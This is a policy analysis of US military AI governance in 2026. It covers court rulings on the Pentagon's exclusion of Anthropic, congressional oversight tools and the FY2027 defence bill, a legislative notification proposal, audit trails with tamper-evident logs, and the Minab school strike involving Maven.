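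Like section 3252, the 2018 law requires the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. It also doubted that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, noting that the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion. That figure shows that Anthropic could survive exclusion from Pentagon work, but it is little evidence of the wider boycott's effect, because Judge Lin had suspended the boycott in March.

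The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* normally requires officials to obtain a joint recommendation and notify the supplier before they exclude it, with an exception for urgent national security needs. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon's need was not really urgent. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. This reasoning gives the Secretary little incentive to hear a supplier before excluding it. Officials are easier to persuade before they have publicly committed themselves, and Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final.

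On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term. Anthropic had advocated for AI safety for years without retaliation.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had already said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, and had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

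In her dissent, Henderson argued that the words around "manipulate" limit its meaning. The law lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions before "otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific examples before it. Henderson therefore read the phrase as covering intentional acts of subversion or deception. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

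*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a widely available case summary from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, wrongly reports that Henderson argued that Anthropic fell within the definition.

Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The National Law Review analysis gives examples from ordinary software. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills could "deny" the government access, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product.

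The wording of the 2018 law gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and chose "manipulate" over "subvert". The majority's reading also does not automatically expose every software company to exclusion, because the Secretary must still find a significant risk, a national security need and no reasonable alternative. But the court accepted Hegseth's findings on all three with little scrutiny. If later courts do the same, the definition will be the main legal limit on this power. Almost any AI developer would meet that definition, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

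### Why the two courts could disagree

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
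| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won | Lost |

The two rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply chain risk. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, as Bot Mutiny reported. A company can honestly enforce its own limits, as Judge Lin found, and still meet a definition that does not depend on motive.

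The courts disagreed about free speech partly because they reviewed different actions, not because the statutes differed. Judge Lin considered the President's order and the contractor boycott, which were much broader than a decision about the Pentagon's suppliers. The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Michael kept negotiating after Anthropic publicly criticised the Pentagon. Katsas thought this suggested that the criticism was not the reason for the exclusion. Judge Lin thought it showed that officials did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur and had wanted to make an example of the company.

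The two courts also disagreed about notice. Judge Lin relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. That decision held that, unless there is a specific need for urgency, the government must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before labelling it a security risk. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit majority found that the need to act quickly justified hearing the company afterwards.

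### What neither court decided

Both courts examined how the government treated Anthropic after its negotiations with the company failed. Neither decided who should set limits on military AI. Judge Lin did not rule that Anthropic's two limits were wise or that the Pentagon had to accept them, and the D.C. Circuit did not rule that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons or that existing law adequately protects Americans from surveillance with AI.

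Michael went further when he welcomed the September ruling, writing that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command." The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a company whose limits it considers risky. It does not stop companies from proposing limits or the Pentagon from accepting them. The Pentagon appears to have accepted weaker limits in its agreements with OpenAI and Google, though excluding Anthropic may discourage other companies from asking for stronger ones.

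In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for other customers. But the ban's scope is unclear. The National Law Review analysis raises the question of whether it covers an accounting or personnel system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a Pentagon contract. It predicts that some contractors will stop using Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the problem. If many do, that would partly recreate the boycott that the government admitted it had no power to impose.

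### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or through the full court ("en banc"). According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues in the petition that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Anthropic also says that the Pentagon bypassed the law's notice protections, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation.

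Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the first argument, criticising the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, but the conflict over notice gives the court another reason to step in.

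The government opposed the request on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal questions important enough for the full court, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

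## What legislatures can require and see

Neither court in the Anthropic cases decided which military uses of AI should be off limits. Congress could do so by passing a law. It does not draft or approve the Pentagon's directives, but it can forbid a use, attach conditions to funding, require officials to submit reports and give prompt notice of decisions, and ask to read secret documents. Officials can weaken each of these powers.

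### Limits written into law

A statute binds the President, and the next President cannot revoke it by memorandum, the way Trump ended Biden's limits on national security AI.

Officials can most easily get around a statute by interpreting it loosely. Government lawyers usually decide what a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, and few outsiders can challenge them. Congress also weakens its limits when it lets officials waive them.

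Practice sometimes drifts away from the law, as custody of American nuclear weapons in Europe had by the time members of Congress toured the bases in 1960.

### Conditions on money

Congress can refuse to fund a programme, forbid spending for a particular purpose, or withhold money until officials take a required action. Field (2026) points out in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that this year's Senate defence bill contains many travel restrictions that last until officials meet set objectives. Two sections limit travel funds for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. Losing a travel budget is a small penalty, but it falls on the official responsible and takes no equipment away from troops.

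Legislatures can use funding to control ships more effectively than software. A target-ranking function may be added in an update to a platform that Congress already funds for other reasons, so the budget may contain no separate item to cut.

An administration can also seek money outside the annual spending bills. For fiscal year 2027 the White House asked for $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The request included $102.5 billion for new technologies and autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon said reconciliation would give it more flexibility, while House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's request into the annual bill. On 5 December the White House budget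 director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the reconciliation bill would probably not pass but hoped to reach the same defence total through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

### Reports, notices and secret texts

Congress already requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons and notice of any waiver of, or change to, Directive 3000.09. Officials can send such reports late, classify them or put very little in them. Hegseth's six identical letters about Anthropic left out the alternatives the law required him to discuss. The letters counted against him in court, but only because the company sued.

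Notification after the fact tells legislators about a particular decision soon after officials make it. It cannot stop the first strike, but it lets members ask questions before many more follow. Its value depends on which events the law covers and how quickly officials must report them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares two American rules. The Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category centred on attempts to kill or capture specific people. For offensive cyber operations, officials need only brief the same committees every three months on the previous quarter. The committees may therefore learn of an autonomous cyberattack only as part of a quarterly summary.

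How an operation is classified can matter as much as the 48-hour deadline. A strike on a vehicle that Maven ranked highly may not count as an operation against a specific person, in which case the deadline would not apply.

Access to classified texts lets members of Congress check the actual rule instead of relying on an official's description. The executive can delay that access, as it did for more than 17 months with NSPM-13, or limit the number of readers. In extraordinary circumstances, a President can at first tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert action. Members who read a secret text usually cannot discuss it with voters, so their main options are to press officials in private or to change the law.

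Congress can avoid relying on the Pentagon's own account by sending auditors from the Government Accountability Office or by questioning suppliers. Questioning suppliers may have become harder because of a November executive order. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter, *Banner Brief*, the order requires companies with federal contracts to tell the White House if Congress questions them about that work. A contractor could still answer, but it might be more guarded knowing that its largest customer was aware of the questions.

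### AI rules in the 2027 defence bill

Congress usually sets military policy through the annual defence authorisation act. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June by 18 votes to 9. Its AI rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority agreed to include.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the Senate bill. The bill would turn the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons into law and add criteria for testing. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would bar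 AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow it to help choose nuclear targets.

The committee gave the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress agreed to both, the office would be legally required to do the checks but would have few people left to do them.

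The bill would also ban AI from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). These bans cover similar subjects to the two limits Anthropic wanted in its contract. The weapons rule is weaker than Anthropic's because it repeats the Pentagon's undefined standard and would allow a fully autonomous weapon that met that standard.

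The Arms Control Association finds the committee's text on surveillance less specific than rival Democratic proposals. One earlier bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would have required the Pentagon to have an individual legal basis for monitoring each person or group, and barred monitoring based only on protected speech. A court could then check whether the Pentagon had met these specific requirements.

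The U.S. Senate (2026) text of the Coons bill would require the Secretary to sort both autonomous weapons and "supporting" AI capabilities by the level of human judgment they need. If the final law keeps that wording, a tool that only recommends targets, such as Maven, could need a formal category, even though Directive 3000.09 excludes it.

The table groups relevant sections of the Senate bill by subject, using the headings in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

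| Purpose | Sections |
|---|---|
| Limits on use | 1653 (human oversight of the use of force); 1651 (guidance and prohibition on certain AI) |
| Instructions on Pentagon policy | 1647 (autonomous weapons and buying AI); 1642 (security standards for AI agents) |
| Suppliers | 1637 (competition in AI procurement); 1646 (alternative models on the Pentagon's generative AI platform) |
| Oversight and reporting | 1048 (rules of engagement); 1071 (notice of sensitive operations); 1607 (quarterly cyber reporting) |
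| Conditions on money | 217 and 219 (travel by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering); 354 (travel by the Secretary's office) |

None of the bill's headings mentions usage policies or "any lawful use" clauses. Sections 1637 and 1646 are the most relevant to the Anthropic dispute, because a Pentagon that can choose among several models depends less on any one company's terms.

The House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon would identify, track, analyse and fix problems that arise anywhere from development to operation. The programme resembles the Senate's repository, and negotiators could easily merge the two. Either would help engineers learn from failures, but congressional committees would also need a right to see the entries for oversight, since a commander has little reason to volunteer a report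 of a near miss to Congress.

A separate House bill goes further. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. At the Iran campaign's rate of about 340 strikes a day, the rule would require many more analysts or a slower campaign. The sponsors may consider the slower pace worthwhile, and the time limit would make Congress reconsider whether the check was still needed.

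### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The House Republican Cloakroom's vote sheet, *Vote Series I* (2026), and Legis1's entry for Roll Call 278 both give that count. MeriTalk's figure of 219 to 206 appears to be a mistake.

Neither chamber's difficulties had much to do with AI. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that most House Democrats voted no because of the war with Iran, and that the House had attached a contested bill on voter identification. In the Senate, Democrats had blocked debate on 14 July, when senators voted 50 to 46 to proceed, short of the 60 votes needed.

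By early December, congressional leaders were reconciling the two versions. They expected to release a final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law, and the public did not know which AI rules had survived. The White House often lobbies for changes at this stage. Last year it backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove a measure on AI chips.

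The bill was already late. Since the 1977 fiscal year, Congress has completed the act in mid-November on average, 45 days after the fiscal year begins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). If this Congress ends in January without passing the bill, it lapses and the next Congress has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). They might write stricter AI rules, though Trump could veto them.

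Section 917 of the Senate bill would establish a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but Hegseth is setting up his own Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress. Support for his command in the defence bill looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. His planners have said he can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress does not grant new ones.

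### Should contracts or statutes set the limits?

While Congress debated, the limits on military AI came mostly from contracts, which are a poor substitute for law. A contract binds only the company and the agency that signed it, so the rules on surveillance can differ between OpenAI, Google and xAI. If the Pentagon searched an American's data in breach of OpenAI's terms, that person would probably have no right to enforce them, because they are not a party to the contract. The parties can also change the terms without a public debate or a vote, and OpenAI and the Pentagon revised theirs within days.

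Contracts also don't cover AI systems that the government obtains without them. If the Pentagon builds its own model or downloads an open one, no outside developer is there to insist on limits. A company's influence also depends on how much the government needs its product, so citizens could have more protection when one supplier is ahead than when five are equally capable.

The argument against using statutes is that they take too long to pass and fix definitions too early. Developers release new models every few months, while this year's bill was held up over the summer by the issues of Iran and voter identification. Definitions also go out of date. In 2023, Pentagon officials widened the exemptions in Directive 3000.09 to cover weapons that defend drones. If the 2012 wording had been a statute, they would have had to ask Congress to change it.

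This is a good reason to keep technical definitions out of statutes, but a weaker one for leaving Congress out. A law can settle who must approve a system, what records they keep and when they tell Congress, since those questions change slowly, and it can leave the Pentagon to define the equipment. A limit that depends on how well a particular model works is better suited to a contract.

The case for a statute is strongest for surveillance, because it concerns citizens' rights more than a product's performance. If Congress made a kind of surveillance unlawful, the "any lawful use" clauses would no longer permit it, whichever company supplied the model. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress in October to include such protections in the 2027 bill.

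### A proposal for notice within 72 hours

In October 2026 Malik and colleagues proposed that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. The rule would cover offensive systems that can start an operation without a person approving each engagement and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

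The proposal builds on three levels of evidence for legal responsibility and adds a fourth for public accountability.

| Level | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Technical | A particular state's system carried out the operation |
| Operational | Which unit or commander configured and activated the system |
| Command | The commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use |
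| Democratic | A civilian oversight body has reviewed the operational and command evidence and published a finding, with secrets removed |

The fourth level carries no legal penalty. The notice would be short. It would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate, and it would describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. The executive would keep the underlying intelligence.

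Officials could satisfy such a rule with an empty form, so the committee could also question, in closed session, the staff who carried out the internal review. Several people would find it harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning than to produce a false written statement. This is plausible, but Malik and colleagues concede they know of no direct test of it in secret oversight. They also acknowledge research suggesting that legislators neglect such laborious checking and prefer to wait for someone to raise an alarm. The researchers hope a dated notice would act as that alarm.

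They cite three past cyber operations as evidence that the rule is needed: Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme; NotPetya, Russian malware that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. They find no legislative review in any of them. Only Stuxnet gives the proposal much support, because notifying the Russian or Chinese legislature probably would not have restrained either government. But the evidence that no committee received a briefing on Stuxnet comes from journalists' reconstructions of a secret programme.

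### Why most oversight committees could not receive the notice

Malik and colleagues then compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that the laws granting committees access to secrets often exclude particular operations. They had expected instead that the committees with the best access would be the most prepared for the new rule.

| Country | Oversight body | Main obstacle to a 72-hour notice |
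|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the Prime Minister must agree that an operation is not ongoing |
| United States | House and Senate intelligence committees | They can receive notice of covert action, but military cyber operations follow separate rules |
| India | Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |
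| Germany | Parliamentary Oversight Panel | It oversees three intelligence agencies, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| France | Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | The law excludes ongoing operations and the government's instructions for them |
| Australia | Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |

By their count, at most one of the six, the American one, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for covert action. They explain this as a bargain in which governments opened their files and committees promised not to second-guess operations in progress. The French rule is especially restrictive because it covers the instructions themselves. The British rule gives a veto to the head of the government being scrutinized.

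The main finding is fairly solid because it rests on the wording of the statutes, but the detailed scores are less so. Malik and colleagues did the scoring themselves, then had a language model repeat it in three separate runs. The model matched their scores exactly in only 53 percent of cases, although all three runs rated only the American committees as clearly able to receive material on a current operation.

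The count is also less representative of legislatures as a whole than it seems, because five of the six bodies oversee intelligence. The American defence committees already receive 48-hour notices about particular military operations. Malik and colleagues therefore suggest amending the quarterly cyber reporting rule to require a notice for each deployment. Congress could do this through Section 1607 of the Senate bill, which would change the same reporting.

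Canada offers a model for the other countries. Its committee of parliamentarians can review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and a minister decides that a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and can no longer block the review once the activity ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to send the authorisation record within 72 hours, even if the review has to wait. Someone outside the executive would then hold a copy, so officials could not quietly rewrite the record after a failure.

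An executive could still avoid the duty to notify the committee if that duty depended on an internal finding about command responsibility, because officials might never make the finding. Malik and colleagues would therefore tie the duty to the authorisation itself, but this does not settle how much one authorisation can cover. If a minister approved a year of autonomous operations against a whole country in a single document, the committee would receive one notice, perhaps months before the system chose most of its targets.

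## Tracing who wrote, approved and changed an instruction

A committee notified of an operation still relies on the account of the officials who wrote the notice. To check that account, it needs an audit trail, meaning records that let an outsider reconstruct who wrote, approved, changed and carried out an instruction.

### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | Who probably holds it |
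|---|---|---|
| Drafts, with authors and comments | Who proposed the wording, and who objected | The office that drafted the text |
| Signatures and dates | Who approved the text, and when it took effect | The Directives Division, or the Secretary's office for memoranda |
| Delegations | Whether the person who approved an action had the power to do so that day | The commander's headquarters |
| Waivers | Which requirements officials set aside, why, and until when | The official who granted the waiver |
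| The version in force | Which text applied at the time | The office that issued it |
| Model and configuration version | Which model ran, with which system prompt, filters and data | The integrator and the cloud provider |
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked and what the system showed in reply | The government network where the system runs |
| The human decision that followed | Who accepted or rejected the output, and what evidence they opened first | The command's staff, and the platform itself |

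These records have to refer to one another. In the earlier example of sixty vehicles, an auditor would start with a strike and look up the officer who approved it. The approval should cite the delegation that gave her that power, and the delegation should cite the commander's order. Without these references, the auditor may have every document and still not know which ones applied.

The Pentagon keeps the first few kinds of record fairly well for formal policy. The front page of the Department of War's rules on issuing policy shows that Robert Salesses approved them on 16 January 2026, that they took effect four days later and that they replaced a 2016 instruction. The page lists the office that produced the text but not the person who wrote it.

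Records of what a model did are harder to keep. The system has to save what the analyst saw, because an auditor can't reliably recreate it by repeating the analyst's request. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, and engineers may have replaced the model since.

Records of AI agents' actions should be even fuller. Davidovic describes agents that can direct sensors to collect more data, divide a goal into smaller ones, remember earlier steps, and decide for themselves when they have enough evidence to recommend a target. A log of only the analyst's request and the final list would leave all of this out.

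### How a tamper-evident log works

People who fear blame may edit records after something goes wrong. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect these edits, though it can't prevent them.

The log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so every hash depends on all earlier entries.

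Real hash functions are too complicated to work out by hand, but a toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Number in the entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A planner drafts a rule against strikes within 300 metres of the hospital | 300 | 000 | 300 |
| 2. A lawyer raises the distance to 500 metres | 500 | 300 | 600 |
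| 3. The commander approves 500 metres | 500 | 600 | 700 |
| 4. An engineer installs version 4 of the model | 4 | 700 | 904 |
| 5. An officer approves a strike on vehicle 27 | 27 | 904 | 355 |

At the end of the day, the headquarters sends the final hash, 355, to an outside body such as an inspector general.

Suppose vehicle 27 was 200 metres from the hospital, and after the strike someone changes entry three to read 50 metres. The hash of entry three is now 250, but entry four still contains the old hash, 700. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

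A more careful forger would also recalculate the later entries' hashes, to 754 and 305, so that the log looked consistent. But the outside body has 355, so the auditor knows that someone altered the log after the headquarters sent that number. The auditor cannot tell from the final hash alone which entry changed. If the outside body had received a hash after every entry, it could confirm that the first two were intact and that the third was not.

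The toy function is easy to cheat. The forger could also change "vehicle 27" to "vehicle 77", which would bring the final hash back to 355. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a change that restores the original hash.

The log protects only the entries people make. If the commander gives an order by phone and nobody writes it down, the chain still looks complete. If an officer records that she checked two sources when she checked one, the false statement still gets a valid hash. Someone could also falsify an entry before the headquarters sends out that day's hash, so it should send hashes often. To find missing entries, auditors have to compare the log with records that other people keep. For example, the number of missiles a ship fired should match the number of strikes officers approved.

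### Lost records and the Signal chat

In 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general had to investigate an operation that senior officials had discussed outside official systems. On 15 March, about two hours before an attack on Houthi forces in Yemen, Hegseth sent the launch and strike times to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including the editor of The Atlantic, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. Officials could discuss and change instructions for an AI system in the same way, although this case did not concern AI.

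According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon could supply only part of the Signal chat, because Signal had automatically deleted the other messages before anyone copied them. A senior official refused to hand over Hegseth's phone. The White House Counsel's Office had compiled a fuller version and emailed it to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon would not share it because it had not created the record. The investigators therefore relied on the transcript The Atlantic published. They concluded that Hegseth and his office had not kept his Signal conversations as official records, although federal law and Pentagon policy required them to.

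An auditor whose authority covers one department can't fully trace an instruction that starts in another. If the adviser had not invited a journalist by mistake, the investigators might have had only the Pentagon's partial copy of the messages. Senators had asked them to examine how White House policy on such messages differed from the Pentagon's, but the investigators had no power to do so.

By contrast, investigators could tell from the records on official systems which version of the plan Hegseth had used. Central Command's commander had emailed the plan over a classified network the evening before the strikes and sent an update about an hour before they began. The times in the chat matched the first email but not the update, and one sentence appeared word for word in both the chat and the first email.

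The investigators had more trouble with Hegseth's decision that the information did not need to be secret. They accepted that the Secretary has the power to declassify Pentagon information, but Hegseth explained the decision in a written statement of 25 July, four months after the chat. In April, a Central Command official had said that the information was still classified and that they knew of no request to change its classification. A dated note from March would have shown what Hegseth decided and when.

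Defense One (2025) reported that the inspector general found Hegseth had broken the rules on using a personal device and an unapproved app, although his spokesman called the inspector general's report a "TOTAL exoneration". Others had broken the rules too. A companion report by the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed how Pentagon staff use such apps and summarised seven earlier reports from 2021 to 2024.

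### The "corrected copy" of a counter-drone memo

An auditor may have a genuine, signed document that is the wrong version. In late September 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons against drones. A "corrected copy" followed, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) compared the two in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

The first version assigned a deputy general counsel to coordinate legal support and help with the review before a weapon enters service. The second version omitted that role. Military organisations must now send their completed legal reviews to the General Counsel's office through the legal adviser of the joint task force that promotes counter-drone weapons. A footnote discloses the omission but gives no reason. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change to Vincent.

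The change is substantive because it affects who handles a legal review, though it may have an innocent explanation, such as a post that the Pentagon never created. An officer who sent a review to the deputy general counsel in October followed the memo as it then stood, but doing so after 5 November would be a mistake. The word "corrected" also makes it unclear whether the first version was ever properly in force. An auditor would need both copies and the dates on which each applied.

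A policy memorandum from the Secretary is the quickest way to change Department of War policy, but it has the weakest version control because the department's procedures for changing or cancelling policy documents do not cover it.

The files may also be one-sided, because officials already have to explain refusals and the memo tells them to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

### Records of AI that writes software

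The Department of War's clearest public rule on recording AI models is in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), its software instruction that took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, their versions and the significant datasets involved. They store this record with the software's security evidence so that people can later trace which parts AI produced. Suppliers of approved AI services must also let "designated authorities" audit and monitor how the Department uses those services.

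The instruction covers combatant commands as well as the offices that buy software. It exempts software funded from research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

These AI rules apply to software development, so a team has to record which model wrote the code that sorts vehicles on a map. This part of the instruction does not require anyone to record the version, the request or the answer when a model sorts the vehicles itself. Other rules may require this, and Maven may log all of it automatically. The Department has already decided that it can identify a model and its version without slowing its programmers too much, so it would be hard to argue that doing the same for target lists is impractical.

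### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Central Command ordered an investigation in March, but the Pentagon has not released the results, so the public evidence comes mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

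The officials described a series of smaller failures rather than one disastrous decision. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that the school was walled off by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

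Before the war, staff loaded the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day. Work on target lists, which had once taken hours, took minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence. The officials did not explain why the staff expected this, and the investigators may not have been able to establish the reason.

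Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to rely on such tools in ways the contract does not provide for. An auditor who read only the contract would learn who was supposed to check the data, but not that some staff thought the software was checking it.

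Specialists in preventing civilian harm never reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut the staff of several Pentagon teams that did this work by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Officials had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but not mandatory, so skipping one required no waiver and may have left no record. The officials could not tell whether a review would have saved the school.

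Much less is public about who approved the strike. Under military doctrine, a target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The findings reported so far do not appear to identify the officer who approved this one or the evidence that officer saw.

The role of AI is also disputed. NDTV reported that the Pentagon knows its overreliance on AI was behind the deaths. That goes further than the officials, who listed AI alongside old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. The false database entry was a human error that began years before the war. AI may have made it more dangerous, because people spent less time on each target and trusted the software to catch mistakes. But a slower process could have missed it too, since nobody had corrected the entry in about nine years.

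It is unclear whether a model ranked the school highly or staff chose it from a list in Maven. Kane and Chaudhry report that Claude helped to generate and prioritise targets that day, but no public evidence shows whether it handled the school. The system's logs could show what happened if they recorded the ranking, the model and what each user opened.

Testing Maven today would not answer it. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, and the Pentagon has replaced Claude with other models. Unless someone kept a copy of the system Central Command used in February, investigators can no longer test it. The order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days may have made such a test harder, because the models were also potential evidence.

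A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. It also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body behind the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened, but according to the officials, some Pentagon staff had known within hours that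 the United States was responsible.

### GAO's review of 14 October 2026

Audit trails need staff to set the rules and check that people follow them. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of the Pentagon's work on responsible AI. Of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's 2022 plan, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, Military Times reported. The division in charge had filled only three of its 10 posts and was unlikely to fill the others while the AI office reorganised.

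The division also runs a council where parts of the Pentagon discuss responsible AI. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Department told GAO that they had faced problems in those months that more collaboration could have eased. According to ExecutiveGov, these could include different readings of the same guidance, which would make an audit harder because two commands could keep different records and both believe they had complied. The council still had no charter defining its members' duties or how often it should meet. GAO recommended writing one and dealing with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October.

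The ten AI uses in GAO's survey, described earlier, each came from a different part of the Department. Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. This may be a good sign, since a team that never looks for risks will not report any. Three officials did not know about monitoring after deployment, which is more worrying because without monitoring there may be no record of what a system did.

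The sample is small, and GAO selected it. The answers came from people who helped build the systems and may have judged their own work generously. The survey shows that these gaps exist, but not how common they are. The figures on the division's staff, the plan's actions and the council's meetings are stronger evidence because they cover the whole of each body or plan.

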